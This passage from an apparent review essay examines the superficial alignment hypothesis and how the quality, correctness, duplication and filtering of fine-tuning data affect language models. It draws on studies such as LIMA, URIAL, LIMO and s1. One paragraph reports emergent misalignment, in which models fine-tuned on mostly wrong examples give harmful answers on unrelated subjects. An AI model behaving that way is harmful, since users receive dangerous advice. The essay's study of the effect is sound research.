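URIAL did less well on a test its creators hadn't built. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, against 8.74 for its official tuned version. The figures for GPT-4's base model were 6.50 and 8.99. Much of the gap came from the second turn, where Llama-3-70B scored 5.09 against 8.51. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, and extending them to two turns raised the second-turn score of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA was also weak in later turns until 30 dialogues were added to its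 training data.

The official models' training went far beyond teaching format, so the remaining gap could be one of ability. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000. With high-quality data, the first-turn scores were almost identical, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, looked for the least training that would work. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the prompts deleted. An LLM judge, with a correction for length, preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on the full prompt-response pairs 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the untuned base model. Training on poems alone gave 22.9%, although the test asked for things like recipes and biographies. Applying three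 hand-written rules to the base model gave 24.4% without any training. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

A model trained on chess games, however, had a win rate of 2.1%, no better than the base model. Developers increasingly include instructions and answers in pretraining data, which would make the successful results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiments on an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and reached similar conclusions.

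For forum data, these results suggest that the responses matter more than the prompts, unless the two are mismatched. When Zhao and colleagues put only the answers from URIAL's examples into the prompt, Mistral-7B did about as well as with the full question-answer pairs (6.94 against 6.99 on the first turn). When they paired each answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04. If fine-tuning works the same way, training on a reply paired with the wrong post from its thread is worse than training on the reply alone.

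### How much "format" has to cover

Mathematical reasoning is a harder case for the hypothesis, because a correct solution involves more than tone and layout. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, on 4,618 long solutions written by a reasoning model. They then damaged the solutions in different ways and trained a new model on each version. They measured accuracy as the average over four mathematics benchmarks.

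| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |

Training on wrong answers lowered the score by only about 3 points, while shuffling the steps removed the entire gain. The model seems to have learned how a long solution proceeds, including when to check a result or abandon an approach, and to have relied on its own arithmetic. This fits the hypothesis only if "format" includes the order of reasoning. There is also a limit to how much wrong content the model can tolerate, since replacing every digit ruined its performance.

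*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally from what it answers. The study compared six base models with their tuned versions on telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones and on judging whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states did well on both tasks, while the models' own answers were often poor. Tuning made the answers about authorship worse on average, but it corrected wrong answers that several base models had given about negated statements.

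Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the hypothesis, because tuning mostly changed how the models used information they already had. However, the changes extended beyond the last layers of the network and were not always improvements. In one experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training data improved answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. A small set can evidently change how a model uses an existing ability in a way that fails on other kinds of text, and checking each example for errors would not reveal the problem.

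### Style levels off, but reasoning keeps improving

The most direct challenge comes from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

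$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^{1/b}. The law has to break down eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the curves were still rising at the largest sizes tested.

GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error to show what was improving. Errors of style and format had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,700 multi-step questions. So models can learn a format from few examples, which the argument for small datasets depends on, but fine-tuning does more than select a format.

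Another comparison shows why LIMA's tests could have missed this. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new mathematics problems, the LIMA copy was right 14.7% of the time and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Using LIMA's own grading prompt, GPT-4o chose the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. It favored chatbot-style responses even when their answers were wrong. On the multi-step questions, however, it favored the more accurate model.

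Accuracy alone cannot show whether fine-tuning has taught a model new abilities or brought out old ones, even if accuracy rises with more data. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 20 attempts before training and 15 of 20 afterwards could, in a sense, already solve it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behaviours more likely from expanding the set of behaviours a model can reach. Supervised fine-tuning can do either, because good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself.

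Facts are easier to test, because a model can't already know about events that happened after its pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 such news events and wrote questions that combined each one with older knowledge, such as who the father of a year's most-streamed artist is. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on these questions from 12% to 37%. Accuracy rose from 27% to 55% for a copy first trained on multi-step questions without new facts. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, though the models still often recalled the events incorrectly. This is compatible with the hypothesis, since "almost entirely" allows exceptions.

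### Measuring the hypothesis in kilobytes

Part of this dispute is about undefined words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. The complexity of a task at a given level of performance is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. If the program can use a trained model, the definition is

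$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P_θ is a program P with access to those weights. Under the hypothesis, many useful tasks need a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

No algorithm can compute this length in general, so the team built working programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper bounds. Some programs contained a prompt with a few examples. Others contained a small training set and fine-tuned the model on it before answering. The longest contained an adapter, a set of trained weights to add to the model. The programs stored prompts and training sets compressed with the model itself, so text the model predicted well took up very little space.

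The experiments covered three base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on three tasks: school mathematics (the GSM8K benchmark), English-to-French translation, and following checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase" (IFEval). Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on mathematics. Translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

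| Task and model | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Olmo3 32B | 0.54 KB | 72.2% |
| Mathematics, Olmo3 32B | 151 KB | 78.4% |
| Translation, Olmo3 7B | 0.50 KB | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| Checkable instructions, all three models | slightly over 1,250 KB | each model's maximum |

In mathematics, about half a kilobyte, most of it the script's code, was enough for most of the gain, and another 150 KB added only 6 points. This helps reconcile the hypothesis with the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, because adaptation can be superficial at 72% accuracy and far from superficial at 95%. But it also leaves the hypothesis weaker, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't say how short a program or how high a score should count.

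Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, no program they tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on mathematics, but after pretraining the best program reached 67.6%. Even after pretraining, high performance could require a very large program. The best result for the pretrained SmolLM3, 58.4%, took a program of about 6.2 GB, roughly the size of all the model's weights. After post-training, the further stages that turn a base model into an assistant, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1.25 KB made little difference. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to access.

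That conclusion is reasonable, but it gives little support for using small datasets. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion unique tokens, including material based on GSM8K and IFEval, so the model had been trained on these kinds of tasks. The best score also rose by 24 points, which seems like too large a gain to come only from making existing abilities easier to access.

The measure is also limited as a guide to choosing data because it counts the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. The mathematics adapters, for example, were trained on a set of 395,000 examples. A short program can exist even if nobody could find it from 1,000 examples, so a program's size in kilobytes doesn't show how many training examples are needed to find it.

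### Wrong examples, then reinforcement learning

If fine-tuning mainly teaches form, examples with the right form and the wrong content should still be useful. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this on the base model OLMo-2-1B. They took 6,913 worked solutions from GSM8K and inserted six kinds of error they had seen a model make, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. A script carried each error through the rest of the solution. They varied the type and position of the error, whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong, and the share of corrupted examples, from 10% to 100%. Including one uncorrupted baseline, there were 361 training sets.

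After fine-tuning on each set, they applied reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and training raised the probability of the attempts that earned more reward than the others. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and the problems came from the uncorrupted GSM8K. The scores below count a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
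|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.00% |
| Correct solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Fully corrupted solutions (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| 8 three-line sums with wrong answers | | 69.30% |

Corrupting the training data lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by about 30 points on average, and reinforcement learning recovered nearly all of the loss. Even with the worst corrupted set, final accuracy was less than 2 points below that with the correct set. Across the training sets, accuracy before reinforcement learning was almost uncorrelated with accuracy after it.

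The strangest result is in the bottom row of the table, where the eight examples had the layout of a worked solution but each contained only a single false sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning supplies the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works. They suggest that fine-tuning on thousands of detailed solutions may also tie the model to one way of solving problems, so that it explores less.

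The 69.30% is probably partly luck. Training on eight *correct* sums led to only 60.93%, and there is no obvious reason why training on false sums should work better. The broader pattern is more convincing, because nearly every set of 8 to 256 simple sums beat all 361 sets of full solutions.

The low score without fine-tuning also supports the idea that the model lacked form rather than ability. The marking required an exact layout for the final answer, and models without fine-tuning formatted their solutions badly. With 32 attempts per problem, such a model solved 80.1%, within 10 points of the others, so it could often find the answer but did not reliably present it in the right layout.

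Errors in fine-tuning data can still do harm. Reinforcement learning repaired the damage because the model's answers could be checked against correct ones, but most forum questions have no answer that a program can check. Without reinforcement learning, wrong solutions did far more harm here than in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Model size may explain much of the difference, since a 32-billion-parameter model that can already do arithmetic is less likely to learn bad arithmetic from its examples, but the kind of error also differed. Misra and colleagues tested only one small model on one dataset, so reinforcement learning may not repair the damage as well with other models or data.

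### The gap in the argument

Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that a small set can be enough. If a model has learned an assistant's format from 1,000 examples, another 50,000 in the same format would add nothing, and the model should stay about as good as it was. Likewise, when Zhou and colleagues increased their filtered Stack Exchange data 16-fold, the scores levelled off but did not fall.

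Task complexity doesn't explain why a small subset can beat the full pool either. Every program that fits in 1 KB also fits in 1 MB, so a higher size limit can never lower the best achievable score. Whoever writes the program can leave out examples that don't help, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the full pool raises the probability of every response in it.

The claim that a full noisy corpus trains a *worse* model therefore also depends on the extra examples teaching something harmful. The hypothesis allows for this, because if a few good examples can select a good format, many bad ones can presumably select a bad format. But noise may not be the only cause of harm. Qi and colleagues filtered out low-quality problems, yet when they increased their mathematics examples from 50,000 to 400,000, accuracy in mathematics kept rising while accuracy on other kinds of reasoning fluctuated and sometimes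 fell.

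## Why extra data can make a model worse

An extra example can make a fine-tuned model worse in three ways. Its answer may be wrong. Its answer may be right but in the wrong style or suited to a different task. Or it may duplicate other examples and take up training steps that new examples could have used. A filter built for one of these problems can miss the others.

### Wrong answers

Researchers can measure the damage by deliberately adding errors to good data. Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, corrupted 20% of the examples in three training sets. In SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, they replaced the answers in those examples with random sentences from the passage. In the third, which asks the model to sort emails by theme, they swapped answers among the corrupted examples.

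Chen and Mueller filtered each set with the same model they were about to fine-tune. They used the model to generate several answers to each prompt, then scored the existing answer by its agreement with those answers and by the model's reported confidence in it. They discarded the lower-scoring half. They then used the newly fine-tuned model to write replacements for bad answers, and kept a replacement only if the original model rated it better with high confidence. The table shows accuracy for GPT-3.5.

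| Training data | SQuAD | Emails | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full noisy set | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
| Random half | 62.9% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| Filtered half | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |
| Corrected set | 81.9% | 56.3% | 73.0% |

Adding a second model, Llama-2-7b-chat, brought the number of comparisons to six. The filtered half beat the full set in five, and the corrected set did best in all six.

On SQuAD, the random half did no better than the full set, so the 17-point improvement came from the filter. On DROP, the random half scored 8.4 points above the full set despite containing about the same share of errors, so more than half of the filter's apparent gain there came from using less data. The reason is unclear. OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning service's settings, which may depend on the size of the dataset.

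The filter also discarded at least 37.5% of the sound examples, because it removed half of the set and only a fifth was corrupt. Correction puts some of the discarded prompts back, which may be why it did better.

The kind of error matters as well as the amount. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of wrong answers and of typing and grammar mistakes when they appear in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. The wrong answers were flipped labels for movie and business reviews, answers to other questions, and translations of other sentences. The scores below, all for 40% noise, are accuracy for reviews, word overlap (F1) for questions and BLEU for translation.

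| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typos in prompts | Bad grammar in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Typos and bad grammar did almost no harm, but they appeared only in the prompts. When the loss covers only the response, as is usual in fine-tuning, the model learns to read typos without learning to write them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that misspelled answers are harmless. Individual scores also vary erratically. On questions, Llama-2-7B fell to 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but reached 73.9 with 40%.

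*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) altered the instructions in 25% to 100% of training examples. Models sometimes benefited, even when the alterations changed the meaning, and could become better at handling messy input. This is a reason to keep a badly spelled user question if it has a good reply.

A model can learn something useful even when 40% of its training labels are wrong, provided the errors are random, because the right label is still the more likely one for any given review. A model that learned the proportions exactly and always gave the more likely label would make no extra mistakes. Real models do worse, probably because they also memorise individual wrong labels, but random errors still partly cancel out, unlike consistent ones.

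Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, tested both kinds of corruption on instruction-tuned models with up to 4 billion parameters. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the answers in a training set of 11,265 examples. When the replacements were answers to other questions, average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero, and the models gave mostly irrelevant answers only when the training set contained little else. When the replacements followed the requested format but contradicted the facts or the request, the models adopted the pattern in about 70% of their answers, and accuracy was around 25% even at high levels of corruption. Larger, more capable models were more susceptible to this second kind.

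For a pool of forum answers, a popular misconception may therefore do more damage than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law to find how much of the data must be correct. The correct share ranged from 10% to 90%. In every field except coding, performance rose sharply as that share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. They conclude that models recover reliably once at least half of the data is correct.

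The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts of bad data, though. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" lowers performance, but according to the results section, the same amount has an insignificant effect. The paper also has no comparison with a model fine-tuned on fully correct data. The baseline was untuned GPT-4o, which already scored between 96% and 100%, so some of the decline could come from fine-tuning itself.

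Ouyang and colleagues also looked for emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. It became noticeable in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and mixtures of good and bad code did not produce it.

Wrong answers do less harm when the training data consists of long mathematical solutions, as the experiment by Li and colleagues suggested. Kopiczko and colleagues split solutions written by Qwen3-8B by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned Olmo3-7B separately on each group. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, and the model trained on correct ones scored 37.3%. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 29.3% and 23.4% respectively. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest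 that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and so showed more demanding reasoning. A long solution can also contain pages of sound working before its mistake, unlike a one-line forum answer.

The skill of the model that wrote the solutions mattered more. Kopiczko and colleagues measured the share of problems a model solved in at least one of several attempts. Quadrupling the number of training updates raised the best result from 55.0% to 66.6% when Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote them, it lowered the best result from 54.0% to 49.5%, although average accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. This suggests that extra data from a poor source can stop helping early.

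### Right answers in the wrong form

Scaria and colleagues also tested training answers that were correct but had their words in reverse order. When only 25% of the training answers were reversed, the models reversed nearly all of theirs, which fits the evidence that models learn a format from very few examples. Even after the researchers put the words back in order, accuracy was only about 45%. A habit found in a minority of forum answers, such as thanking readers for upvotes, might also appear much more often in a model's answers than in its training data. The baseline models were not fine-tuned on the clean examples, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from fine-tuning in general.

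More realistic evidence comes from mathematics. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on three different sets of worked solutions.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 16.5% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 72.8% |

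The model performed worse after training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples than it did before. Ye and colleagues attribute this to uncurated reasoning chains. The model could already solve many of the problems, and training it to imitate weaker demonstrations probably replaced a good approach with a worse one.

A more direct test of solution quality sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how well the steps were explained and checked. Models trained on the best level scored about 15 percentage points higher on AIME 2024 than models trained on the worst.

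*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained on solutions to the same 1,000 questions, taken from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The model trained on solutions from Google's Gemini averaged 35.8% on AIME 2024, and the one trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which are long and full of self-checking, averaged 56.3%. The automatic grader from s1 marked 53.6% of the Gemini solutions and 63.0% of the DeepSeek-R1 solutions as correct. Kopiczko and colleagues found that wrong final answers mattered little, so this difference in correctness is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points. The style of reasoning probably explains more of it.

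An example can also be good but belong to another task. The academic exercises in FLAN v2, for instance, suited exams but not chat. A filter that only checks for mistakes would keep all of them.

### Duplicates

In a training run of fixed length, each repeat of an example replaces a fresh one, and with enough repeats the model starts to memorise the text. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. After they removed duplicates, models produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) links the harm to a shift from generalising to memorising. Repetition particularly damaged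 induction heads, parts of the network that continue a pattern by finding an earlier instance of it.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, estimated how much computation repeats waste. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. Fresh documents always supplied 90% of the tokens, and a smaller set of documents, repeated R times, supplied the other 10%. If T is the total number of training tokens, the number of unique tokens in the repeated set is

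$$D_r \approx \frac{0.1\,T}{R}$$

so more repeats mean a smaller repeated set. The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. For the largest model, the fitted peak was at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. A few repeats of a large set are almost as good as fresh data, and a model can memorise a tiny set without using much of its capacity, which may be why the worst case lies in between.

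At the worst setting, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the computation, wasting about a third. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the waste should have been about 10%, so the repeats seem to have interfered with what the model learned from everything else. However, the estimate of a third depends on a curve fitted to only six models, and the loss rose by no more than 4.2% in any experiment.

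These results seem to conflict with those of Kopiczko and colleagues, whose models improved when they saw the same solutions dozens of times. But the two experiments repeated data differently. Kopiczko and colleagues were fine-tuning, and they repeated every example equally often, so no example displaced the others. Chat logs repeat some text more than the rest, so a heavily copied template would take up a large part of every epoch, and extra epochs would not reduce its share.

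### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a pool has 10,000 examples, of which 30% are bad. A filter keeps 90% of the good examples and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 6,300 good and 600 bad, so the subset has 6,900 examples, of which 8.7% are bad. In general, if b is the bad share of the pool, and the filter keeps a fraction k_g of the good examples and k_b of the bad, the bad share of the subset is

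$$b' = \frac{b\,k_b}{b\,k_b + (1-b)\,k_g}$$

The ratio k_b / k_g determines how much cleaner the subset is. The table applies worse and worse filters to the same pool.

| Good examples kept | Bad examples kept | Size of subset | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 6,900 | 8.7% |
| 90% | 50% | 7,800 | 19.2% |
| 70% | 50% | 6,400 | 23.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 5,000 | 30.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 4,600 | 39.1% |

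A filter that keeps half of the good examples and half of the bad ones is no better than random selection, because it halves the data and leaves the share of bad examples unchanged. The last filter is worse than random because it keeps a larger share of the bad examples than of the good ones, as a popularity filter might on a forum where jokes get the most votes.

A filter's value also depends on the share of bad examples in the pool. In the first row, the filter removes 2,400 bad examples and 700 good ones. On a pool with only 5% bad examples, the same filter would remove 400 bad examples and 950 good ones. The share of bad examples would still fall from 5% to 1.2%, but the developer might reasonably prefer to keep the good examples.

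The arithmetic treats all bad examples alike, which is optimistic. The 600 that pass the filter are probably those that most resemble good answers, and they may share the same plausible mistakes. A low share of bad examples can therefore understate the harm they do. The developer also can't tell from this share whether the cleaner subset will train a better model, because removing 3,100 examples can itself make the model worse.

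### A theory of when to discard data

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, work out this trade-off exactly for a very simple model. Each example is a point x with d coordinates, drawn from a normal distribution. Its true label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a flat boundary it falls. An arrow at right angles to the boundary is enough to describe it, so the theory needs only three directions:

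- the truth, w_*, which gives the correct labels;
- the labeller, w_g, which gives the labels in the training data;
- the pruner, w_o, which decides which examples to keep.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how well they agree. For the labeller and the truth, this cosine is ρ, and the share of wrong labels is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

The formula holds because the labeller is wrong only between the boundaries of the two directions. If the angle between the directions is θ, these boundaries enclose two opposite wedges that together take up a fraction θ/π of the circle. At ρ = 0.9 the angle is about 26 degrees and 14.4% of the labels are wrong. At ρ = 0 half of the labels are wrong, which is no better than guessing.

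The labeller makes consistent errors, so more data can't average them out. A classifier trained on unlimited, unfiltered data learns to label examples as the labeller does, and gets the same 14.4% of them wrong.

The classifier is the w that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\frac{(x_i^\top w - y_i)^2}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad p_i \in \{0,1\}$$

where y_i is the labeller's label and λ sets a penalty on large weights. As in the fine-tuning loss, p_i = 0 removes an example. The pruner treats examples close to its own boundary as hard and those far from it as easy. A keep-hard rule keeps every example with |x·w_o| below some threshold, and a keep-easy rule keeps those above it. In a second version of the theory, the pruner also rejects any example whose label it disagrees with. (Scoring the difficulty of real text is much less straightforward.)

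Dohmatob and colleagues derive the exact test error when n and d are both very large. It depends on the agreement between the three directions, the amount of data per dimension, the penalty and the rule. Their theorem on optimal pruning then assumes that data is plentiful, the penalty is negligible, and the pruner and labeller agree at least somewhat. For any fixed fraction of examples to keep:

- if the labeller and the pruner are both nearly perfect, keep-hard gives the lowest error;
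- if the labeller is imperfect but the pruner is nearly perfect, keep-easy gives the lowest error.

When labels are correct, the points near the decision boundary are the most informative about where it lies. An imperfect labeller is most likely to mislabel those same points, so leaving them out removes many of the errors.

The theorem compares rules that keep the same number of examples, so it doesn't show whether to discard any. To find out, Dohmatob and colleagues calculated the error of a keep-hard rule and of random selection in four situations, varying the fraction of examples kept.

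| | Accurate labeller | Poor labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Abundant data | Keep a small set of hard examples | Keep everything |

Keeping everything was best in three of the four. Discarding data won only when there was plenty of it and the labels were accurate.

A pool of forum answers seems closest to the fourth case, with abundant data and a poor labeller. The table covers only keep-hard and random selection, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless there. By the theorem, keep-easy would be the better rule if a good pruner were available, and rejecting suspect labels might also help. Dohmatob and colleagues associate keep-easy with the "more is more" principle, which is misleading because keep-easy discards as much data as keep-hard when the fraction kept is fixed. In practice, selecting for difficulty is risky when the labels are unreliable,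 because hard examples and wrong labels tend to occur together.

Their description of the calculation also contains a slip. For the keep-hard rule, they give the pruner the same agreement with the truth as the labeller, and set the cosine between pruner and labeller to 0.5. This is impossible when the labeller is perfect, because both directions would then match the truth and their cosine would be 1.

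In simulations across 15 settings with 200-dimensional data, the error predicted by the formulas was always within 5% of the measured error. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using one model to label images and select the training set for another. Keep-easy worked better when the first model had been trained on 160,000 images, but keep-hard worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. Repeatedly retraining a model on all of its own labels made it worse, while retraining it only on hard examples with labels judged valid kept its performance stable.

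### LIMO, s1 and the hardest problems

LIMO and s1 appeared in early 2025 and seemed to extend LIMA's result to difficult mathematics. Ye and colleagues chose LIMO's 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, preferring problems that strong models often failed. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Gemini write the solutions. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could answer, then drew 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions.

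The s1 experiment is the better test of selection because it compares subsets with the full pool they were drawn from. On AIME 2024, the model trained on the selected 1,000 examples scored 50.0%, one trained on a random 1,000 scored 36.7%, and one trained on the full pool scored 53.3%. The test has 30 problems, so the gap between the selected set and the full pool is one problem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the selected set to 20 points in favour of the full pool. Selection cut training from 394 GPU-hours to 7, but there is no sign that the other 58,000 examples made the model worse.

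Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of data needed depended on the difficulty of the problems. They divided the 30 problems into 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard ones, based on how well various models did. About 1,000 long solutions were enough to bring Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct above 90% on the medium problems. On the hard problems, accuracy kept rising with more data.

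Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to reconcile the two findings. They collected these scores for all of AIME 2024:

| Training examples | Accuracy, all problems |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 50.2% |
| 59,000 (the s1 pool) | 53.3% |
| 1,000 (selected from the s1 pool) | 56.7% |

And these for the 12 hard problems:

| Training examples | Accuracy, hard problems |
|---|---|
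| None | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 47.9% |
| 1,000,000 (OpenThinker2) | 64.9% |

By their account, the base model is a strong labeller for most AIME problems, so a small set of hard examples is enough to refine its abilities. For the hardest problems, it is a weak labeller and needs more data to build basic skills.

The tables are poor evidence for this explanation because their rows come from several datasets and research teams, not from one controlled experiment in which only the number of examples changed. The s1 model's 56.7% in the first table also depends on a technique that was not used on the 59,000-example model. When s1 was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Without that extension, s1 scored 50.0%, lower than the model trained on the full pool.

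Differences in measurement are as large as the effects being measured. Sun and colleagues averaged eight attempts per problem and measured 35.8% for the original s1 model, over 20 points below the published score. They suggest that single-run scores can be inflated.

Their own experiments also cast doubt on the contrast between average and hard problems. They trained one base model on different-sized samples of correct solutions from the same DeepSeek-R1 collection. Accuracy on *all* 30 problems rose from 55.7% with 1,000 examples to 66.7% with 10,000, then fell to 63.8% with 20,000. More data helped on average too, at least up to 10,000 examples, so the paradox the theory is meant to resolve may not exist.

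The theory does not fit these experiments well. Its labeller, which produces the answers in the training data, corresponds to Gemini in s1 and to DeepSeek-R1 in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, and its learner corresponds to the base model. But the theory's learner is a classifier that starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model starts with knowledge from pretraining, which Ye and colleagues consider essential. When they fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same LIMO examples, it scored only 10.0% on AIME 2024. The proofs concern linear models and the direct tests used photographs, so neither shows that the same rules apply to fine-tuning language models.

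The "more is more" result did not hold for the 4 extremely hard problems, where the models' accuracy stayed at or near zero at every data size, including a million examples. Sun and colleagues found that the models kept applying standard methods where a problem needed an unusual one. But in 2025, a model that could run Python code solved these problems in 25% of its attempts. Today's strongest models answer nearly all AIME problems correctly, so the "hard" and "extremely hard" labels describe what was difficult for fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models in early 2025.

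## Votes, acceptance and user reactions as signs of quality

The cheapest way to separate good training examples from bad ones is to use reactions that a site has already collected, such as votes on forum answers or ratings of a chatbot's replies. Developers get huge numbers of these almost for free. But the people who gave them weren't labelling training data, and their reactions depend on many things besides whether a model should imitate the text.

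### What each signal records

| Signal | Who gives it | What it records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote or downvote | Any reader who votes | Approval or disapproval of a post | Posting time, size of the audience, the score already showing, humour, agreement, the community |
| Accepted answer | The person who asked | An answer that solved the problem, or seemed to | Which answers had arrived by then, how much the asker knows |
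| Moderator's decision | A volunteer or employee who enforces the rules | Whether a post broke the site's rules | How strict the rules are, how much moderators have time to read |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A chatbot's user | Satisfaction with one reply | Flattery, agreement |
| Follow-up message | A chatbot's user | A correction, a repeated request, thanks or a change of subject | Satisfied users often just leave |

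Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, according to the data card for Stanford Human Preferences (2023), a dataset of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. Reddit also displays the scores, and a high score attracts more upvotes. A comment's score can therefore differ from what it would have been if the same readers had voted independently.

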